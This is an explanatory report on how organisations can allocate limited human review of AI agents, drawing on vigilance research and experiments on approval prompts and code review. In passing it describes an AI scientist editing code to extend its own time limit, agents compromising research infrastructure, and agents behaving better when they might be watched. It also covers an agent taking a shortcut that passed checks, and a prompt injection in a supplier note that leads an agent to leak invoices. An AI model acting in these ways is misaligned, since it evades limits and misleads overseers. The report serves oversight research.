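# How to allocate scarce human review of AI agents: launch, updates, incidents and random checks

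## What human review of an agent does and why it is scarce

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent takes a goal, such as refunding a list of customers, and plans how to reach it. It then acts on the plan by running code, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Organisations that use agents usually have people check some of this work. Agents produce far more of it than the available people can read, so organisations have to choose what to review.

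Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent and uses a broad one, an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. The terms for review are not settled either, so this report defines three. The transcript is the stored record of what an agent read, wrote and did during a task. A review is a person's check of one item, which can be a proposed action, a plan, a finished piece of work or a transcript. The review budget is the number of reviews the available people can do in a given time.

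A fault is an action or output of the agent that causes harm, or would if nobody stopped it. For example, an email that would send one client's data to another is a fault even if a reviewer catches it in the drafts folder. The fault rate is the share of items that contain a fault. The catch rate is the share of faults in reviewed items that the reviewer notices and stops. It doesn't count faults in items nobody reviews, so a team with a catch rate of 90% can still let nearly all faults through if it reviews only 1 item in 100.

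### Before, during and after the work

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, sorts oversight by timing. People can steer an agent before it starts, monitor it while it works, and audit it after it finishes. The primer draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test coding agents on ordinary lab tasks.

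Steering means setting limits and settling plans. A deployer can restrict which folders and outside services the agent reaches, cap its computing time, or require approval before certain actions. The user can also go over the plan with the agent and supply context it lacks. One such decision applies to every later task and takes up almost no more of people's time. But somebody has to foresee what will go wrong. The biologists argued over how much of the scientific method to write into the agent's instructions. With sparse instructions, the agent had to fill the gaps with its own assumptions, but very detailed ones would leave the scientists doing much of the work they had meant to hand over. The agent must also be unable to change the limits set for it. When the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist" in 2024, some experiments overran the time allowed, and the system tried to edit the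 code to extend the limit.

While the agent works, a person can approve its actions one at a time or interrupt it. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe the usual device, a checkpoint at which the agent pauses until a human gives permission, clarification or some other input. Approval lets a reviewer stop a harmful act before it has any effect. In exchange the agent stands idle and a person has to be on call, and people tire of the arrangement. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default for approval of each action. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch between the agent's starting work and its stopping.)

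Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every step and intervene when something needs redirecting. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how often people should have intervened. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex, where approving each step becomes impractical.

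An audit happens after the agent has acted, so the reviewer can take time and see the whole task, but any harm may already have happened. Much of it can still be undone. When Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But someone has to notice the harm first, and the transcripts are long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which researchers asked a team of five agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages over this trivia question and left a log of 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

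Checking only the answer is quicker, but it can miss the fault. One of the laboratory's tasks was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging the speed of each fly and then averaging across the group. The agent used a single fly instead of the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's, so the final numbers fell within the accepted range and the scientists at first believed that the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they went through the steps behind the result, which took knowledge of how such an analysis should be done. Passi and Singh argue that every form of review needs this kind of knowledge, since a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. They want deployers to give reviewers time, training and the authority to halt the work, and to treat review as part of the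 job rather than an extra duty on top of a full workload.

### The stages of a deployment

At launch, the agent does real work for the first time, and earlier tests give only a rough idea of its fault rate on that work. The next stage, steady running, is usually the longest, and most tasks in it go well.

An agent's fault rate can drift during steady running because its work can change even when the agent doesn't. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and its longest turns grew somewhat shorter over the same weeks. Anthropic guesses that new users brought different work and that existing users had returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks for their jobs.

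Updates interrupt this stage. The developer may replace the underlying model, or the deployer may add a tool, rewrite the agent's instructions or widen its permissions. After any of these changes, earlier reviews are a weaker guide to what the agent will do. New permissions are easy to overlook because the agent may make the same mistakes as before, only with the ability to do more damage.

An incident is a fault that has done harm or come close. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it under tighter restrictions. After an incident, people need to know what happened, whether it has happened elsewhere, and whether the agent can keep working. They have little to search if the organisation kept no transcripts. Passi and Singh advise deployers to decide in advance what counts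 as an incident and who may demand the records.

### How much there is to review

OpenAI's research staff now run agents for more hours than they work themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, counting sub-agents started by other agents. An hour of agent time may produce a lot to review or almost nothing, so the figure does not directly show how many reviews are needed. Still, a researcher who watched agents one at a time all day would see less than a third of what they did and would have no time for research.

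People are also stepping in less. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 35% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 13% in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the share doubled from 23% to 46%. The agent's own running time can be quite different from these human hours. Most unattended stretches are short. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds at the start of 2026, and only the longest 0.1% went past 45 minutes. Luo and Leon-Garcia mention a 25-hour run by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A review budget therefore has to cover many small items and a few very large ones.

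### What a review is worth

The plainest benefit of a review is that it may stop one harmful act. On average that is worth

expected benefit = fault rate × catch rate × harm averted

and the review pays when the result exceeds its cost. Suppose an agent issues refunds, 1 in 100 of them is wrong, a reviewer notices 60% of the wrong ones, and each wrong refund costs the company $400. The expected benefit of checking one refund is 0.01 × 0.6 × $400, or $2.40. If the check takes two minutes of a person paid $45 an hour, it costs $1.50 and is worth doing. Should a better model bring the fault rate down to 1 in 200, the benefit falls to $1.20 and the same check loses money, although wrong refunds still go out.

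A reviewer also chooses how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which an existing fault takes κ minutes to find on average. Repairing it on the spot takes R minutes, and letting it through loses c minutes later. The first minute of looking has roughly a 1/κ chance of finding an existing fault, so it saves, on average, the fault rate times (c − R)/κ minutes. That minute is worthwhile only if the fault rate is above κ/(c − R). With κ at 5, R at 10 and c at 600, only work that is faulty more than about 0.85% of the time deserves a check. The model assumes at most one fault that matters per item and a reviewer who searches at a constant rate, and Lijo's own test of it used AI reviewers, not people. The direction of the result is sound enough, though. As faults become rarer, each one caught has to avert more harm for review to be worthwhile.

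Both calculations count only the fault in front of the reviewer, but a review can have other benefits, such as uncovering the cause of repeated faults. If five wrong refunds a week come from one ambiguous sentence in the agent's instructions, stopping one refund saves $400, while getting the sentence rewritten saves $2,000 a week for as long as the agent runs. To do this, the reviewer needs time to find out why the fault occurred and a way to reach someone who can change the instructions.

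Reviews also measure the fault rate, which nobody knows until people have checked a fair amount of work. Even a review that finds no fault helps estimate the rate. Lijo calculates that an organisation must check 352 items in a row without finding a fault to be 95% confident that the rate is below the 0.85% threshold, assuming the checkers miss nothing.

Some agents may also act differently when they have signs that someone is watching. If an agent behaves better whenever it might face a review, the prospect of review lowers the fault rate even on tasks that nobody reads. But an agent that can tell which tasks people will check may look safer in the reviewed sample than it is elsewhere. A deployer would need evidence about the particular agent before counting on the prospect of review to improve its behavior.

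### A running example

A hypothetical organisation has an agent that does 10,000 tasks a week. One task in 500 contains a harmful fault, which makes 20 faults a week. The reviewers have a total of 100 hours a week and spend six minutes on each review, so they can review 1,000 tasks, or a tenth of the total. These numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and a real organisation would not know its fault rate at the start.

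If the reviewers pick their 1,000 tasks at random, those tasks will contain an average of two of the week's 20 faults. At a catch rate of 50%, the reviewers will stop an average of one fault a week and the other 19 will go through. The 50% is a placeholder for measured rates, which depend on the task and the reviewer. In more than a third of weeks, the reviewers would stop no faults at all. They can stop a fault only if the agent's work waits for review before taking effect. If they read the transcripts afterwards, they will still find an average of one fault a week, but can only try to repair it.

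At one fault stopped per 100 hours of work, the formula implies that random review is worthwhile only if the average fault does more damage than those hours are worth. A deleted customer database may do that much damage, but a mistyped calendar entry plainly does not. In six minutes, a reviewer reading 240 words a minute would also get through only about a fifth of the log from the question about presidents' birthplaces. These reviewers would therefore be working from extracts or finished outputs, and a 50% catch rate could be too optimistic.

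Choosing riskier tasks to review could stop more faults than improving the reviewers' catch rate. With random selection, their 1,000 weekly reviews include only two faults, so even a catch rate of 100% would stop only two a week. If they could instead pick out tasks that were faulty five times as often as the average, the 1,000 reviews would include ten faults, and reviewers would stop five at the old catch rate of 50%.

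## Why people miss rare faults

The reviewers in the running example encounter two faults in every 1,000 reviews, or one every 50 hours at six minutes a review. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied people who look for rare targets, first radar operators and later radiologists and airport screeners. Their results suggest that even skilled reviewers who try hard will have a low catch rate.

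### The vigilance decrement

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals the longer they watched their screens.

Mackworth reproduced the job in a laboratory. A thin line like a clock hand moved around a white background in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Participants watched it for two hours and had to report the double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, and then declined more gradually until the end.

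This fall in detection during a watch is called the vigilance decrement, and hundreds of later experiments have reproduced it. The decline is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. Demanding tasks can cause it within a few minutes. Mackworth also tried to prevent it. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

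The size of the decline depends on the task. People do worse when signals are brief, when they cannot predict where or when a signal will come, and when uneventful stimuli arrive in quick succession. A person watching Mackworth's clock could miss a double jump by looking away for a moment. The psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the field in the early 1970s and concluded that detections do not decline if the signal stays in view.

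A catch rate can be steady but low. In some experiments, people monitored 6 to 36 sources at once for several hours. Their performance hardly declined, but they missed many signals throughout.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for saying "fault"

A reviewer can miss a fault because it looks like ordinary work, or because it looks odd but not odd enough to report. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains why the share of signals detected cannot separate them by itself.

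Suppose a reviewer feels some level of suspicion about each transcript, on a scale where clean transcripts average 0 and faulty ones average 2. Each group has a standard deviation of 1. The groups overlap because some clean transcripts look strange and some faulty ones look innocent. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 2. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer reports a fault. A faulty transcript below the threshold is a miss, and a clean one above it is a false alarm.

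The table applies this to the 1,000 weekly reviews, of which 2 contain a fault and 998 don't.

| Reviewer | Sensitivity | Threshold | Faults missed | False alarms per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags readily | 2 | 1 | 16% | 158 |
| Flags reluctantly | 2 | 2 | 50% | 23 |
| Discriminates poorly | 1 | 1 | 50% | 158 |

The reluctant reviewer and the one who discriminates poorly both miss half the faults, so only their false alarms show that they have different problems. The reluctant reviewer could catch more by flagging more. The other already raises 158 false alarms a week and needs better information or more knowledge of the work.

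The example also shows why reviewers set higher thresholds when faults are rare. With 1 fault in 500 tasks, a transcript at suspicion level 2, the average for faulty transcripts, has only a 1.5% chance of being faulty. A reviewer who wanted to be right as often as possible would set the threshold at about 4.1 and miss 98% of the faults. The threshold of 1 is best only if a miss is about 500 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true for a deleted customer database, but the reviewer has to keep it in mind through hundreds of clean transcripts, and colleagues are likely to complain about the false alarms long before anyone notices a miss.

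### What changes during a long watch

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about the vigilance decrement, the decline in how many signals people detect as they keep watch. That year, one pair of researchers attributed the decline to a higher threshold for reporting a signal, while another pair, using a different clock task, found that sensitivity fell. By the late 1970s, the usual view was that sensitivity fell only when stimuli came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

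See and colleagues challenged that view in a 1995 meta-analysis. As Klein and Feltmate report, it covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found an average loss of sensitivity with a fairly large effect size of 0.71. Among tasks where people compared physical signals with a remembered standard, the effect was 0.72 at a fast pace and 0.38 at a slow one. But sensitivity also fell in tasks that didn't require this comparison.

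Later critics pointed to a flaw in the measurements. People in these experiments raise so few false alarms that the rate can hardly fall. If their threshold for responding rises, they miss more signals but their false alarms stay the same, and the standard formula then shows a loss of sensitivity that hasn't happened. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to watch for words naming four-legged creatures. Some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which drew more false alarms than words for everyday objects would. When the researchers compared only the four-legged creatures with these lures, the rise in threshold remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but don't think they justify concluding that sensitivity never falls.

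A newer method varies the strength of the signal and plots how often people report it. A higher threshold shifts the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses, in which a person responds without having taken in the stimulus, lower the top of the curve because people miss even obvious signals. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) compared how 99 young adults performed in the first and last parts of a watch and found evidence of all three changes.

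McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a study of 356 participants. They presented 40 stimuli a minute in visual noise to encourage a loss of sensitivity. Thresholds rose and lapses became more common, but the data gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. By contrast, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reports an experiment in which measured sensitivity fell greatly over 18 minutes, but much less among people who received periodic feedback. The experiment's sensitivity measure was based on hits and false alarms, so the critics' objection may apply to it.

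The better-controlled evidence therefore favours higher thresholds for reporting and lapses of attention as explanations, although Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, note that no single theory accounts for the whole decline in detection. If the same holds for agents' work, a reviewer late in a session can still recognise a fault when someone points to it, but fails to report some faults because they have stopped reporting doubtful cases or are thinking about something else while looking at the page.

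### The low-prevalence effect

Whereas the vigilance decrement develops over a session, the low-prevalence effect depends on how often targets appear, and it occurs even when people can look for as long as they like. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had ordinary volunteers search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. Tools appeared in 2% of the images in one condition, which had 2,000 trials, and in 50% in the other. Wolfe (2016) reports in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that people missed significantly more tools when they were rare and also raised fewer false alarms, which is the pattern a higher threshold produces. Across many such experiments, lower prevalence alone has raised the miss rate from about 10% to 30% or 40%.

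Professionals show the effect too. Wolfe and colleagues gave radiologists a set of 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With the radiologists' consent, they also slipped the same cases into the hospital's normal screening work over many months. The added cases hardly changed the cancer rate there, which is about 3 or 4 per 1,000 women in North American screening. In normal screening, the radiologists missed about 30% of the inserted cancers, more than double their miss rate in the half-cancer set. Estimates of the share of cancers missed in ordinary screening run from 20% to 30%, and Wolfe suggests that low prevalence could account for perhaps half of those misses. Newly trained airport screeners and specialists reading cervical cancer tests showed similar effects.

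In one influential account, a searcher has two thresholds. The first is how much evidence they need to call something a target, as in the reviewer example. The second is how long they will search before giving up. Rarity can affect both, so a searcher may look at the target and dismiss it, or stop before reaching it. Eye-tracking studies have recorded both kinds of failure.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026), the largest synthesis of this research, combined 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1–30%) with medium prevalence (40–60%) from 29 publications. Thresholds were 1.8 standard deviations higher at low prevalence (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 2.1), while the difference in sensitivity was small and compatible with zero. The researchers found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. They could obtain data for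 fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons, and smaller studies tended to show larger shifts, so 1.8 may be too high. However, it would take a great deal of missing contrary evidence to eliminate an effect of that size.

Thresholds rose by almost one standard deviation more in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right than in studies without feedback. Caruso and colleagues' explanation is that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback shows that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Feedback at the end of a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all the estimates for it came from a single publication.

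Promptly telling reviewers that each transcript was clean could make them less likely to report the next fault. Withholding feedback doesn't give them an accurate idea of the fault rate either. A reviewer who misses half the faults and never hears about the misses will see 1 fault in 1,000 transcripts when the true rate is 1 in 500. Those misses may then lead the reviewer to raise the threshold for reporting a fault even further.

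### Wandering minds

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, June 2026) suggests a different explanation. In the experiment, people searched for a coloured letter T among Ls on their own computers. The analysis covered 60 participants, who each completed 1,420 searches without feedback. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 of them and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else.

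People in the 10% group missed a larger share of the targets, as expected. Everyone was less accurate when their minds had wandered, and the drop was larger in the 10% group. The researchers then compared statistical models of accuracy on the displays that contained a target. The best model included mind wandering but not prevalence. It outperformed the models that included both by factors of about 8 to 10, and models without mind wandering fitted far worse. A second measure of fit did not clearly separate the models that included mind wandering.

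Dewis and colleagues think it likely that rare targets make people's minds wander more, that wandering causes misses, and that rarity also has some direct effect. Ruling out a direct effect would contradict two decades of research.

Even this more modest conclusion needs some caution, because the experiment varied prevalence but only asked people about mind wandering. People in the 10% group reported more of it after displays with a target, but there was no clear difference after displays without one. Nobody could know in advance whether the next display would contain a target, so boredom should have affected both. Perhaps finding the T made people more confident that they had been paying attention, in which case missing it caused some of the reported wandering.

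The two explanations may also overlap. Someone whose mind has wandered and who answers "nothing there" out of habit misses more faults and raises fewer false alarms, much like someone with a higher threshold for reporting a fault. The difference matters a great deal in practice because instructions to report doubtful cases can only help someone who is reading the cases.

### Automation complacency

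Automation complacency is the tendency to watch a system less closely the more reliable it has been. Automation has long moved people from doing a job to supervising a machine that does it. The National Academies point out that problems of vigilance come back when the machine malfunctions or something unusual happens. The supervisor then has to notice a rare event in work that normally needs no help.

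Unlike the low-prevalence effect, complacency also affects whether a person looks at all. A busy supervisor will take time from whatever seems least likely to go wrong. Up to a point this is sensible, because checking a more reliable agent prevents less harm per hour. But it can cancel much of the benefit of better agents. Suppose an agent makes 20 faults a week and people check all of its work but catch only 60% of the faults, so eight get through. If a better agent makes only 10 faults and its good record leads people to catch just 20%, eight still get through, though the organisation may believe that its risk has halved.

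Trust can also outlast the conditions that justified it. An agent that has handled small refunds correctly for months has earned some trust with them, but its supervisor may go on to check large refunds just as lightly, or the same agent's work after an update. An automated monitor (a program that checks the agent's work and flags some of it) can add to the problem, because a reviewer who knows the monitor has passed a transcript has another reason to skim it.

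Complacency may explain part of the rise in automatic approval among experienced users of Claude Code, although they also interrupted the agent more often.

### From clocks and X-rays to transcripts

The vigilance decrement applies most directly to a person who watches an agent live. Actions scroll past, so a moment's inattention can be enough to miss a harmful one, which may take effect within seconds. A reviewer can read a stored transcript at their own pace and go back over it, which removes the features that made Mackworth's task so hard. Reading a transcript is closer to reading a mammogram, so the low-prevalence effect is probably more relevant.

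Reviewers also have to work out what the symbols in a transcript mean, and research on this kind of task is much less consistent. In experiments from the 1980s, people watched pairs of digits for certain combinations. Their detection fell over time when the rule was simple and rose when it was more complex, although another laboratory failed to reproduce the rise. In a more recent study, *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley showed participants four three-digit numbers for a second and a half and asked which of two overlapping distributions they came from. Between the first four minutes and the last four, participants lapsed more often but made more precise estimates. These changes were modest and partly offset each other. The result is mildly encouraging for people who read code, though a fifth of the trials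 contained a signal and participants didn't have to follow an argument across several pages.

Reviewers can miss a fault in a long transcript because they never look at it. Radiologists now often scroll through scans made of hundreds of slices, and Wolfe found signs that failing to look at the target accounts for a larger share of misses in these scans than in flat images, possibly because readers overestimate how much they have covered. Someone who jumps around a long log could easily make the same mistake. A reviewer with six minutes for a half-hour log will leave most of it unread in any case, and adjusting the threshold won't catch faults in the unread part.

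Laboratory volunteers also know what they are looking for, such as a double jump or a letter T, but an agent's faults come in many forms, some of which nobody has seen before. When Wolfe and colleagues placed a picture of a gorilla in a set of lung scans, only 4 of 24 radiologists reported it. The radiologists were searching for small white nodules, and the gorilla was large and black. A reviewer checking for leaked customer data could similarly miss a command that deletes a backup. People who find one fault can also become less likely to find a second, so reviewers still need to read a transcript to the end after finding an obvious error.

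Recognising a fault in an agent's work also often takes specialist knowledge, as the fruit-fly analysis showed. The low-prevalence experiments mostly used targets that people could identify once they looked at them properly. Reviewers who don't understand the code have low sensitivity from the start, so they will miss many faults even when faults are common. The closest existing job may be network security analysis. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes analysts who investigate long queues of automated alerts, most of them false, to find a few real attacks. They need to understand each alert and stay attentive through all the harmless ones.

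The laboratory miss rates are a poor basis for predicting a reviewer's catch rate. Most of the low-prevalence studies put targets in 2% to 5% of trials, whereas the running example has faults in 0.2% of tasks. Caruso and colleagues found larger threshold shifts where the gap in prevalence was larger, so the effect could be stronger for agents' work. But many of those studies also gave feedback after every trial. Reviewers of agents seldom get such feedback, and its absence would make the effect weaker. Experiments in which people review real agents' work give a more direct estimate.

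## How often people catch an agent's faults

### Approving single commands

In 2026 Anthropic measured how often people stop a coding agent from running a dangerous command (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment and approved or refused its commands. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran, even if the tester approved it.

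Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated monitor that checks actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the monitor would have allowed, so adding their decisions to the monitor's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Both missed 110 commands.

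The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. The testers' refusal rate could have fallen because they needed stronger grounds to refuse as the session went on, or because their attention lapsed more often. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when each tester would see it. If people who click through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the difference reflects who they were rather than how long they had been working.

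The testers also had little to lose. A developer whose own database is at stake has more reason to read the prompt, so 13.6% may be too low for real projects. Knowing about the evaluation could have made the testers more careful, or led them to assume that the organisers had made everything safe. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text and paid developers in a chart caption, but doesn't report how well they understood shell commands or how many harmless commands they refused. Without the number of harmless commands refused, it's unclear whether they failed to recognise the danger or hardly looked.

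Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it published the results to explain why auto mode would replace manual approval as the default on most of its plans from 14 August. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for a modest bias to reverse. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the monitor is better than constant requests for approval, but points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asks for independent confirmation of the company's separate claim that auto mode resists instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

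Weaker evidence from real use points the same way. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Human judgment has a clearer advantage when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond its instructions. The monitor missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the dangerous action but misclassified it as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history,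 and the user knows what they agreed to without having to infer it. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What the reviewer can see

Someone who reads an agent's request for approval can still miss a fault. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Midway through the task, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

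The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and gave four groups different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
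| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People refused somewhat more requests of both kinds when they saw more information, but they also got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. If we treat each group as one reviewer, sensitivity, which measures this ability, rises from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the summary. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The summary's advantage over the log could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals with the summary to 4 more.

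In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who judged every action separately let through about 40% of the overreaching actions. Another group, who first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, let through about 60%.

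The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision until the day. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 on the day. They answered fewer prompts than the people who judged every action, an average of 10.9 against 18, but they also stopped fewer overreaching actions. The experiment shows that asking people less often won't necessarily make them judge better, but it cannot show why this group did worse, because Yan compared whole designs.

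### Checking finished work

A reviewer of finished work has more time and more to examine. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each and an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

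Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a reviewer's confidence would be a poor way to decide which work needs a second look.

In 65 of the 71 misses, the programmer did at least one thing beyond running the required check. One task called for a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this fault, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

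Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers made only generic checks in 23 cases, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases the programmers examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect. The programmers misread that evidence in five cases and recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four, which left 26 successful repairs. Two other repairs happened without a targeted test.

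Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went to repairing the defect, but they also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught it (62% against 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking. Skill also seems to have mattered. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The rate varied even more between defects, from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

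Performance improved from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. Participants didn't check more often afterwards, but more of them recognised the defect. Practice and suspicion could each explain some of the improvement. One participant concluded from the results that the questions might contain a trap, which a reviewer of routine work would have little reason to suspect.

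A visible failure may also make people more attentive for a short time, perhaps only until they see one correct result. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the mix of tasks differed between the groups, though the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. Over the whole experiment, participants did about as well after a visible failure as before one (40% against 39%). The researchers treat the brief improvement as suggestive.

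*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display of the agent's steps, people missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

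These experiments give very different catch rates:

| Experiment | Items reviewed | How common the faults were | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands during coding | One per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code | 1 task in 3 had a silent defect | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Requests for approval | 1 in 2 | 45–76%, depending on the display |
| Yan | Every action in a simulated day | 7 in 18 | About 60% |

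The lowest rate comes from the experiment with the rarest faults, which fits research on low prevalence, but the experiments also differed in their people and tasks. None had faults as rare as in the running example, where 1 in 500 actions is faulty and 1,000 random reviews a week include two faults on average. Reviewers there would stop about one fault every four weeks at a catch rate of 14%, and about three at 39%. The 14% may be too low, because they have six minutes for each review, far longer than people usually spend on a permission prompt. Still, the 50% assumed so far looks too high for faults this rare.

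### Plans and single actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it begins. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. One explanation is that they read plans more closely. A plan is written in ordinary language and comes at a natural pause, while the user is still thinking about the task, whereas a permission prompt interrupts other work and often shows a line of code similar to those in earlier prompts.

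The rejection rates alone don't show that people read plans more closely than single actions. If 39% of plans and only 3% of actions were unsatisfactory, people who read both equally carefully could produce the same figures. Most single actions are probably routine, whereas a plan contains many choices that a user might want to change. Someone may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, yet overlook a dangerous step in it. To test whether closer reading explains the difference, researchers would have to put the same fault in a plan and in a single action and compare how often people catch it.

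Interviews offer some support for closer reading. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 12 of them from the researchers' own large technology company. The developers described questioning the agent's design choices and revising plans with it, partly so they would have less to review and fix later. One sometimes wrote the central piece of code himself when the agent's plan kept missing the point.

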